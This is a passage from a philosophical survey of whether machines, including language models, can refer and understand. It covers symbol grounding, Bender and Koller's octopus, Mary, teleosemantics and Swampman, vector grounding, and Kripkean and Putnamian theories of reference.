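Rapaport's main example is Helen Keller, whom an illness left deaf and blind at nineteen months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, gave her a doll and spelled "d-o-l-l" into her hand. Keller learned to copy the finger movements, but she later wrote that she had not known she was spelling a word or even that words existed. Some weeks later, water ran over one of her hands while Sullivan spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other, and Keller realised that the movements named the water. Both the water and the word had reached her through touch. On Rapaport's account, she came to understand the word by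 linking her internal representation of it to her internal representation of water.

The example makes it plausible that understanding a word requires such an internal link. It is weaker evidence that syntax is enough, because water caused one of the two representations. That representation's link to the finger-spelling does not explain why it stands for water and not for coldness or pressure on the skin. Rapaport thinks that the rest of the network explains much of this, and he accepts that some indeterminacy may remain. If he is right, a robot with suitable internal links could both refer and understand. However, he also holds that isolated symbols have very little meaning, so a state that tracked water but had no other connections would provide hardly any understanding.

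### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's argument against pure symbol manipulation and asked what a system would need for its symbols to have a meaning of their own. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese symbols. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions, but they already had a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought no one could learn Chinese as a first language this way, even with access to all of Chinese literature. If he was right, a language model trained only on text could not learn what its words mean, however much text it had.

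His solution starts from the senses. To recognise horses, a system first forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors. These let it judge how alike two sights are, but not which of them are horses. It then extracts the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, such as donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn such features. A system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way can learn "zebra" from a description:

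zebra = horse & stripes

A system that had grounded the words in a description of a zebra could recognise one the first time it saw it. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad estimates that a person who had connected about 1,000 words directly with the world could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. He thinks blind people can learn about colour from descriptions because they have grounded enough other words through their remaining senses.

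The cat program from the start of this report only attaches a name to a category. Harnad grants that such a system picks out the things it names, but he says the names do not yet mean anything and are "just an inert taxonomy". For "horse" to have meaning, the system must be able to combine it with other names into statements such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes". His view directly challenges the criterion because it allows a system to pick things out reliably using names that have no meaning.

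A model trained only on text has the opposite problem. It combines words skillfully, but it has no direct connection between "apple" and apples. Harnad calls this connection grounding, and he holds that without it the words don't refer to anything for the model itself. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he admits that ChatGPT's abilities are surprising and that nobody fully understands them, but he suspects that regularities in language at a very large scale help explain them.

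A model that also takes images and recognises photographs of apples seems to have at least part of the connection. Harnad sets a much higher standard in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*. He requires a robot that can deal with the things its words refer to just as a person can, without any time limit, and he regards anything less as a fragment. The dictionary argument shows at most that a system must connect some of its words directly with the world, which is not enough to support Harnad's standard.

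Harnad thinks that Searle's Chinese Room argument fails against a robot that met this standard. Searle could run a chatbot's entire program himself and report that he understood nothing, but he could not become the robot in the same way, because seeing and grasping require sensors and moving parts as well as rules. Harnad leaves open whether the robot would feel anything.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

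The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by saying something, such as getting someone to open a window, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between the two:

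M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if speakers can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Listeners do this using the situation and the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same from one occasion to the next.

In their example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

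The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can call it a great idea, repeating what B has said about other things, but it cannot build the catapult or work out what would happen if someone did. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them in self-defence. The octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller add that its earlier messages made sense only because A gave them a meaning, an argument based on the intentions behind words.

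They use the example to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, because the training data contain neither the intents nor what the intents are about. They also tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which gave useless replies. Current chatbots answer it sensibly, so the example has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. A defender of the argument can reply that chatbots learned from a great deal of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two islanders' messages. But this reply concedes that a system can give good practical advice without grasping meaning, so the octopus's failure with the bear is not good evidence that it fails to grasp meaning.

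Bender and Koller also say that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. If so, it does not refer to coconuts, and a supporter of the criterion can agree that it does not understand "coconut". But if A always mentions rain when it rains, the octopus will have an internal state that predicts rain on A's island, at least while the cable works and A tells the truth. By Armstrong's definition, that state is a symbol for rain, even though the octopus could not recognise rain if it saw it. A supporter of the criterion therefore has to say whether reliable reference requires recognising a property or only having a state that predicts it.

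### Mary and the demand for experience

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and television. When she says "red", she clearly refers to the same property as everyone else, and she could find red objects with an instrument that measures light. Yet when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, although he later changed his mind. Philosophers disagree about what Mary lacked.

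On Jackson's original reading, what it is like to see red is a fact that Mary did not know. This gap in her understanding concerns an experience rather than the colour of tomatoes, so a supporter of the criterion can say that she already understood the property of being red. This reply fails for the property of having an experience of red. Mary could refer to that property too, and with a good enough brain scanner she could reliably tell who had it. If she still did not fully understand it, the criterion is false for at least one property.

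Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that Mary learned no new fact and instead gained abilities to recognise, imagine and remember the experience. Recognition fits the criterion well, because without instruments Mary could not have told red from green. Harnad's post *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (2023) also notes that she gains this ability. Imagining and remembering fit less well, because neither is a way of picking something out. Philosophers such as Elgin and de Regt, who tie understanding to abilities, have some reason to say that Mary understood less before she left the room.

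Brian Loar and others think Mary lacked a phenomenal concept, a way of thinking about an experience that people normally acquire by having it. The new concept refers to something she could already think about in scientific terms, much as "the evening star" refers to a planet that someone may already know as the morning star. On this reading, what she refers to has not changed, so a criterion based only on reference leaves out what she gained. A supporter of that criterion could deny that her understanding improved, since she could already answer every question about how red things affect the eye and brain. But it seems more natural to say that she now understands the experience in a new way.

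Even so, the example concerns only experiences and perhaps the properties that people know through them. It gives no reason to think that understanding what a burglar or a prime number is requires a special experience. In the post about Mary, Harnad argues more generally that it feels like something to understand what any word means, and that understanding depends on this feeling. If so, a robot that used every word correctly but felt nothing would refer without understanding. In *Doing and Feeling*, he accepts that the contact with the world needed for grounding may involve no feeling.

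This would be a serious objection to the criterion if Harnad could show that understanding requires feeling. But he also says that nobody knows what feeling contributes to what people can do, so no test of a robot's behaviour could settle whether it understood. Searle answered a similar worry about other people's minds by saying that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out whether they do. This is fair, but it doesn't show that we are attributing a feeling. People notice a difference between hearing a language they know and one they don't, but they can also do more with the language they know. Even the man in the Chinese Room, whose written answers are equally good in both languages, could act on a warning in English but not on one in Chinese.

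## The view that a state must have the function of tracking a property

Searle and Harnad denied that a correlation with hamburgers or horses is enough to give a machine's symbols a meaning of their own. Many philosophers who see no obstacle to meaning in machines also think correlation is not enough, because it leaves no room for mistakes, such as taking a bee for a fly. They try to explain why a state represents only some of the things that cause it. Most appeal to the state's function, the job it acquired through evolution, learning or design.

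### The frog and the bee

When something small and dark moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal and the frog darts out its tongue. The object is usually a fly but occasionally a bee. It seems natural to say that the signal means "fly" and that the frog is wrong about the bee.

The simplest causal theory does not allow for error, because it holds that a state represents whatever causes it. Bees as well as flies cause the frog's signal, so the signal represents bees too, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the theory counts every apparent error as a correct use. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem, because the theory gives the signal the content "fly or bee" when it should be "fly".

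Measuring correlation does not settle which property a signal refers to. Suppose that over 100 moments a frog faces a fly 40 times, a bee 10 times and nothing 50 times, and that the signal occurs exactly when an insect is present. The signal then carries about 0.61 bits of information about flies but a full bit about "fly or bee". Usher's theory picks the candidate with the highest mutual information, so it wrongly picks "fly or bee". Armstrong can call the signal an imperfect symbol for flies, but it is also a perfect symbol for "fly or bee", and his definition does not explain why we should prefer the first description.

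The related distality problem is about which cause in a chain a signal represents. Light from the fly and a pattern on the frog's retina also cause the frog's signal, and the signal correlates more closely with them than with flies. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober say that "the hard problem" for theories that use only probabilities and causes is to solve the disjunction and distality problems together.

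### Dretske's learning period and indicator functions

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that it comes to respond to the right things, such as dogs and not foxes. The state keeps that content after training, so if a fox later triggers it, the learner mistakes the fox for a dog.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a fox shown to the learner just before training ended would also have triggered the state. The learner may therefore have learned "dog or fox", in which case the later response to a fox is correct. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" would explain the learner's content by the content of the teacher's thoughts. The theory also doesn't explain the content of the frog's detector if the frog hatches with it already working.

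Dretske's later theory relies on functions instead of a teacher. It starts from a strict notion of indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, C is certain whenever R occurs:

P(C | R) = 1

Dretske identified what a state represents with what it has the *function* of indicating, because indication itself can't be false. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it stops indicating this if squirrels begin to press the button. A state acquires its function when some process, such as conditioning, gives it control over a movement because of what it indicates. A signal can then have the function of indicating flies even when a bee triggers it, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Fodor doubted that the theory's strict condition is met often enough, since the signal must never occur without a fly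 while it is acquiring its function.

Dretske worried that it can be unclear which property a state has the function of indicating. His example was ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. These bacteria need to avoid oxygen, and the magnets pull them down towards oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held above them can lead them upwards to their death. Their own magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. A thermostat raises the same question, because its state may indicate the temperature of the room or only the current in its wire.

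In 1986 Dretske answered that a state definitely represents the more distant condition only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it. The bacteria, the thermostat and a frog whose detector is fixed all fail this test. People pass because they can learn to tell the temperature from a thermometer or from frost on a window. But the test seems to rule out any representation an animal has from birth, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition for having content.

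### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, makes no use of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out three conditions for a state to mean "dog":

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, whatever happened in the past.

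A fox triggers a person's "dog" state only because the person mistakes it for a dog. If dogs stopped triggering the state, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if the person learned to recognise foxes. The third condition excludes cases such as Pavlov's dogs, whose saliva does not mean "food" even though they came to salivate at a bell because food had made them salivate earlier.

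The theory works less well for the frog. If someone painted every fly white, flies would no longer trigger the signal but bees would, so the bees' effect does not depend on the flies'. Both depend on the frog's response to small, dark, moving things, which in turn depends on patterns on the retina. Similarly, if someone cut the wire between a thermostat and its thermometer, temperature would no longer affect the switch but current still would. By Fodor's conditions, the thermostat represents current, as Armstrong also concluded.

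A creature with several senses does not depend on any one pattern of stimulation, but then there may be no single basic law on which all the others depend. Critics also ask why foxes should affect the brain only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that the brain state already means "dog", which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state represents what it has the function of tracking, or of helping its users deal with. Supporters usually define a thing's function as the effect it was selected for in the past. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. Selection can also occur through learning within a single lifetime.

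Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the system that uses a representation, which she calls the consumer. The consumer of the frog's signal is a prey-catching system, which helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. On her theory the signal therefore means "frog food", and it is in error when a frog snaps at an inedible bee. The signal had to coincide with food often enough for frogs to benefit from using it, but it need not have been very reliable.

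David Papineau begins with desires. On his account, a desire's content is the result that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is whatever must be true for actions based on it to satisfy the desire. If a person who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief that guides the action is that there is food in the fridge. Desires that nobody has had before are a problem for this account because they have no history of selection. Papineau can say that people build them from concepts that already have content, but he then has to explain when that is allowed.

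Karen Neander ties content to what a perceptual system has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to that. Responding to small, dark, moving things helped frogs to eat, so the signal represents small, dark, moving things. On this theory, the frog makes no mistake about the bee, but a frog with damage to part of its brain does make a mistake when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand. Neander answers the distality problem by arguing that the frog responds to light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse, so the signal represents the object.

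The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case on which Millikan's and Neander's theories disagree. A mutation gives some colour-blind creatures, the kimu, a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and the climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place with fewer snorf, because avoiding snorf is what helped the kimu survive. Pietroski found this implausible, since a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result, while on Neander's theory the state represents red.

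Fodor took such disagreements as evidence that a history of selection does not settle what a state represents. Each theory gives a definite answer about the frog, but the frog's history does not show which theory is right. Neander's best argument comes from vision science, which generally explains how an animal detects visible features before explaining how it detects anything hidden. This supports her answer for simple perception but does not settle what determines the content of a concept such as "food".

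Teleosemantics does better with the earlier example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. The same animals have both organs, but the organs have different effects. If training favoured a detector because it responded to heartbeats, the detector's function is to track hearts, even though every animal it flags also has kidneys.

On this theory, a thermostat can also have the function of tracking temperature. Engineers chose its parts because the current follows the temperature, so a thermostat whose thermometer is in the sun misrepresents the room's temperature. However, this function depends on the engineers' purposes, just as a column of mercury in a glass tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge depending on how people use it. Purposes are themselves about things, so a theory of where aboutness first comes from cannot rely only on functions of this kind.

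### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a creature, known as Swampman, that comes into existence by chance and matches a living person molecule for molecule. Swampman talks and acts just as that person would. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so selection has not given any of his states a function. Teleosemantics therefore implies that when he first says "I'd like some coffee", neither his words nor his thoughts are about coffee. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this "an arguably bad result".

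Some defenders accept this result. They regard teleosemantics as a theory of what representation is in the actual world, and they don't think intuitions about an impossible-sounding accident should decide whether it is correct. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Nicholas Shea grants that Swampman has no settled content at first but holds that learning and feedback would soon supply it, which makes the result easier to accept. After a few successful trips to the coffee machine, some of Swampman's states would have a history of helping him get coffee.

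The post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* replies differently, crediting Swampman with meaningful thoughts from the start. It argues that we can best make sense of those thoughts as optimised to match the world, much as we make sense of a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming a wish to win. This agrees with most people's intuitions, but it gives up the claim that content depends on what actually happened in the past, and makes content depend instead on how well a certain explanation fits Swampman now.

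### Do language models have functions directed at the world?

Language models have no evolutionary history, but their training resembles selection because developers repeatedly adjust a model's weights in whatever direction improves its score. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that genetic mutations are random while these adjustments are not. This difference probably doesn't matter much to a theory that already counts learning as selection.

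Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply teleosemantics to such models. Harnad had asked how symbols could mean anything if they connect only with other symbols. The vector grounding problem is the same question about the long lists of numbers that a language model computes with. They distinguish five kinds of grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation of "dog" with |
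|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements that involve dogs, as the system represents them |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation with another. Harnad's own solution is sensorimotor, and it does not explain why an internal image of a dog is about dogs. For the same reason, they think that adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the problem.

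On this view, a state has referential grounding only if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about something in the world through a causal chain, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. Some proponents of this view think language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that this inherited connection is unlike the close contact between animals and their surroundings that teleosemantics describes.

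The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, a model scores well when it predicts the next token. If every text said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the model would score well by predicting "Sydney". Because success depends on the words, selection seems able to give the model's states only functions concerned with words. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 work by the philosopher Patrick Butlin for this doubt about whether the model's history connects it with the right sort of thing.

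Their main answer is posttraining. In a simplified example, judges prefer answers with more truths and fewer falsehoods, and training makes those answers more probable. An answer's success now depends on the facts, so training favours internal states that carry information about the world. These states acquire the function of tracking facts, and the model misrepresents something when they fail to do so.

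They argue more cautiously that pretraining can sometimes have the same effect. Tracking the situation that a text describes may be more efficient for a model than memorising the many ways of describing it. Their best example is Othello-GPT. This model was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, but it developed internal states that track the board and affect its predictions. They expect this only in limited areas, because few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's.

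The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that posttraining is not why language models are so impressive, and that it would therefore be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether they mean anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's internal states have meaning doesn't depend on how impressively the system performs. Simple animals have meaningful internal states, and a complicated system might have none.

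A more serious difficulty is that judges can reward only what they believe. If they share a mistake, training favours answers that fit it. The model's states may then have the function of tracking what judges accept, which raises the frog's problem again. One could answer that developers use judges to get true answers, but that makes the function depend on the developers' purposes, as with the thermostat. The difficulty is smaller where developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests, because whether the code passes does not depend on a judge's opinion.

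The theory also has a machine version of the Swampman case. Suppose an untrained model happens to start with the same weights as a trained one. The two would give identical answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states refer to anything, at least until the other receives some training. By Armstrong's definition, however, the two models have the same symbols.

Tests of present behaviour therefore cannot confirm that a state has the required history. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) examined an agent in a simple grid world and a set of pretrained word vectors. In both, they found evidence that a chosen mechanism contributes to current performance, but they could not certify that training had kept it for that reason.

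### Word vectors and what they represent

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), Mallory applies Millikan's theory to one algorithm for producing embeddings, the vectors that represent words. An earlier talk abstract from Umeå University, with the same title, identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec. Word2Vec dates from 2013 and has none of the later training that chatbots receive.

Mallory argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) starts with a grocery list, which can be an inventory that describes what is in a bag or a shopping list that directs someone to fill it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the splash does both at once, signaling danger and sending other beavers diving for cover.

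According to Mallory, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. The vector for "cat" would then represent facts about the word "cat" rather than about cats. This supports Butlin's doubt in the simplest case, where training rewards only success with words. It does not show that a chatbot's states are limited in the same way, because their history includes other kinds of training.

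### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no prior meaning, but objects to the requirement that other parts of the system use a state in the right way. If this means using the state as a guide to what it is about, the system already represents things, and the theory assumes what it was meant to explain.

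One possible reply is that a state can acquire a function without first being used as a representation. Suppose a mutation connects some rabbits' visual systems to their muscles, so that a certain brain state makes them freeze. At first, the state merely causes the freezing. If dogs usually trigger the state, and rabbits that freeze escape more often, selection spreads the connection and gives the state a function.

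Wu's objection is stronger when applied to more demanding kinds of representation, which the rabbit story does not explain. A system can combine these representations, reason with them, and register when they fail. A history of training also does not show that a language model uses a state because of what the state is about, rather than only because of its statistical relations to other states. Wu does not claim that teleosemantics is wrong about which content a state has once a system represents things.

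### Representation or understanding

Teleosemantics helps with a choice that the referential-success criterion leaves open, since Armstrong's definition doesn't specify the range of environments. A history of selection limits that range to situations in which tracking the property helped keep the state in use. The number of bees around today therefore doesn't affect what a predator's warning signal means.

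The theory also allows a state to refer to a property without tracking it reliably. An animal that misses a predator may die, while a false alarm does little harm, so selection may favour an alarm that is usually wrong. Such an alarm still represents predators because its function is to track them. To refer *reliably*, a state must also perform its tracking function well.

Even a state that has the function of tracking a property may not be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleological theories are not usually theories of how people grasp or understand meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not addressing whether language models understand anything, and they think grounded states are unlikely to be sufficient for understanding. Fodor would require less, since he held that the right connection with a property is enough for having the concept.

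In its pond, the frog's signal reliably does what it was selected to do, so on Neander's theory the frog reliably refers to small, dark, moving things. The criterion therefore implies that the frog understands the property of being small, dark and moving. But the frog can only use the signal to snap. A supporter of the criterion can call this a very limited understanding, but the frog can't explain anything or work out what would happen if things were different.

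Swampman is the opposite case. If he is a duplicate of a doctor, he can diagnose patients as well as the doctor can from his first day. Philosophers who think understanding is an ability have good reason to say he understands medicine, even if teleosemantics is right that his thoughts do not yet refer to anything.

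## The view that machines inherit reference from human speakers

Teleosemantics explains what an internal state is about by the history of that state, while another tradition explains what a word refers to by the history of the word. On this second view, the printed word "cat" can refer to cats whatever the cat program's own states are about. If this is right, a machine can refer to almost anything people have written about, even without a camera or training that rewards it for tracking the world.

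### Kripke on names

The tradition began as an attack on an older theory of names, which philosophers usually trace to Frege and Bertrand Russell. On that theory, people associate each name with a description, and the name refers to whatever the description fits. Searle allowed a cluster of descriptions and required the bearer to fit most of them, or the most important ones. In both versions, someone who uses a name can in principle tell its bearer apart from everything else, so referring to something requires knowing something about it.

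Saul Kripke replied that speakers often have too little information for this. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, a description that also fits Murray Gell-Mann, yet they refer to Feynman when they use the name "Feynman". Other speakers have the wrong information, but a person who thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein when using his name.

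Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a similar example. Luke, a logic student who has never heard of Peano, reads a one-sentence article that says "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He repeats the claim in a text message, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. The only substantial description Luke connects with "Peano" fits Gödel, so on the older theory his message would be a true statement about Gödel. It seems instead to be a false statement about Peano.

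Subtler descriptions may escape the objection, and Koch (2025) notes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that philosophers are still developing them. Luke might, for example, think of Peano as "the man whom my community calls Peano", but that description would not help him recognise Peano or say anything true about Peano's work, so it would give him hardly any understanding of who Peano was.

In Kripke's alternative picture, somebody first fixes what a name refers to by pointing to the bearer or describing him. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. A later speaker refers to the bearer because a chain of communication leads back to him, even if the speaker has forgotten where he heard the name. Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not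 meet this condition. Kripke thought words for kinds work in much the same way. People introduce "gold" for the kind of stuff that certain samples belong to, and others learn the word from them.

### Putnam on water and elms

Hilary Putnam's examples concern kinds, which matter more to the referential-success criterion than names do. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". Putnam held that the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each population had been using it for. An Earth speaker who visited Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water" would be mistaken, although she couldn't tell.

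Armstrong's definition gives the same result only if the set of environments, E, includes only the speaker's home planet. If E covers both planets equally, her internal state predicts "liquid that looks and tastes like water" better than it predicts H₂O.

Putnam's other example is about people who cannot tell an elm from a beech and know only that both are trees. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", she has said something false, which she could not have done unless her word "beech" referred to beeches. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Some members of the community can tell the trees apart, and everyone else uses the words for whatever those experts would apply them to. Tyler Burge later made a similar argument about people who only partly understand a concept such as arthritis.

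### COREF and the word "square"

DeVault, Oved and Stone, in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (2006), asked whether a machine could borrow a meaning in this way. Their example was COREF, a dialogue program that worked with a person to identify objects on a screen. It had an internal symbol, *square*, which it applied to any object x that met this condition:

x is a rectangle, and length(x) / width(x) ≤ 1 + ε

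The tolerance ε allows for measurement errors. If ε were 0.1, the program would count a rectangle 10 cm wide and 10.9 cm long as a square. In one session, COREF had to get its partner to pick out a solid red rectangle, but it called the object a square. The partner asked whether it meant a rectangle, and COREF said no. When the partner objected that there was no square, COREF ignored the remark and added that the square was solid.

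DeVault and colleagues reject three explanations of why COREF did not mean *square* by "square": that its rule was wrong, that it could not pick out squares accurately, and that it had never perceived one. People who confuse elms with beeches, or who have never seen an elm, would fail the same tests, and we should not deny meaning to a machine on grounds that would also deny meaning to the people who use it.

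They propose a condition they call societal grounding. The speaker must have acquired the symbol from contact with the thing or from someone who used a word for it, and must keep adjusting the symbol in response to what other people say and what the speaker perceives. If a machine estimates that about 93% of elms are no taller than 30 metres, and a local expert tells it that a 32.7-metre tree is an elm, the machine should revise its estimate and retrain its image classifier on that tree. COREF made no such changes when its partner corrected it.

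This condition may be too strong by their own standard. A gardener who ignores every correction and calls a beech an elm still seems wrong about the tree, so his word must mean *elm*. Similarly, COREF's partner treated its statement as false. It may be better to say that COREF's word did mean *square* but the program misused it.

Whatever the right condition for reference is, DeVault and colleagues treat understanding as a separate matter that comes in degrees. A speaker understands more about what "elm" means as her beliefs about elms become more accurate and she gets better at recognising elms. On their account, a machine could mean *elm* from the start while understanding very little about elms.

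### Strings with histories

Bender and Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a language model's training text is more than form, because people used its words to refer to things, and that those uses connect the words to the things whether or not the model can discover the connection. Luke, for example, refers to Peano even though he is wrong about where his use of the name comes from.

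Mandelkern and Linzen contrast Luke's message with a trail that ants happen to leave in the sand, in the shape of the same sentence. The trail is not about Peano, because nothing connects it with him. If a language model trained on Luke's article prints the sentence, they think whether the result is more like the message or the trail depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. They take chatbots' fairly ordinary conversation as preliminary evidence that it does, but do not claim to have settled the matter. Someone might also require a member of the community to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Language models should meet that requirement easily, since connections between words are what they learn best.

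Their last example is Izzy, a person who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined the linguistic community and can refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that reference does not require seeing or touching things, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we may be relying on this when we take his messages to be about anything.

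### Whether reference requires an intention

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag objects that Kripke's chain consists of speakers' intentions to preserve a reference, not merely of causes and effects. If models have no intentions, the chain stops at the training text.

Mandelkern and Linzen had partly anticipated this. Reference cannot depend on an intention to talk about whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel and yet he is not talking about Gödel. A more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does, which small children have without being able to describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have such an intention.

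Ostertag also argues that history alone does not explain reference even for people. An explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen has to mention some difference between the two, but every sample of H₂O that people have called "water" also contained oxygen, so the word's history leads back to both. Adding that people defer to chemists does not solve the problem, because chemists mean one thing by "water" when they need a warm bath for a reaction and another when they are studying isotopes.

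This is a gap in the theory, but it concerns how a word first gets its reference more than how later users inherit it. English speakers somehow came to use "water" for the compound rather than for one of its elements. If a language model can join their practice, it inherits that reference, whatever the explanation for it. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model had suitable intentions or if reference did not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

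Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. Kripke required an intention to follow earlier usage in order to rule out cases like the aardvark, where a new user breaks with it. Forming that intention when first hearing a name is one way to ensure continuity. After that, a speaker only has to avoid deciding to use the name differently, since people usually say names without thinking about whether they match other people's usage. In a language model, training ensures continuity, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts do. Koch extends the argument from names to words for natural kinds, such as "elm", and for social kinds, such as "money".

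Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, replies that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where what the philosophers meant makes no difference to the count. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of its training, which is weak evidence. The comparison also understates what a model learns, because if the books made different claims about Peano, a model's predictions about him would change while the count would hardly change.

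Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's statements are true or false because its designers intended it to produce true answers. Simpler machines already work this way. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer even though no employee has him in mind. On this view, an accidental duplicate of a language model, which nobody had designed or trained, would not make true or false statements.

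Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to the whole approach. They argue that the causal story covers, at best, names and words for kinds. It is hard to say what object the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to, and what "here" and "us" refer to depends on where the speaker is and whom the speaker means. They also hold, like P. F. Strawson in 1950, that people, not words, refer. A reader sees the same marks in Luke's message and the ants' trail, but treats them differently because she assumes that Luke was trying to say something.

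Even so, Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to check what an AI system writes. They suggest that its text can be *about* electrons, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as if a person had written it, although neither the system nor its words refer to electrons. This may not avoid the problem, because if a sentence can be false of electrons, something in it or in its use must pick electrons out.

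Their claim that only people refer matters more here, because it concerns who or what does the referring. Mandelkern and Linzen defend the view that a model's words refer, as does Koch, but all three leave open whether the model itself refers. If a word can refer even when the system that printed it does not, then we cannot conclude from the word's history that the system meets the criterion's condition.

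### Words with two meanings

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a word's history often leaves several candidates for what it refers to. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that this is what she means. Most people would still judge that she said something false. The word "bat" has one history that leads back to the animals and another that leads back to the equipment, and Sita's intention determines which one applies.

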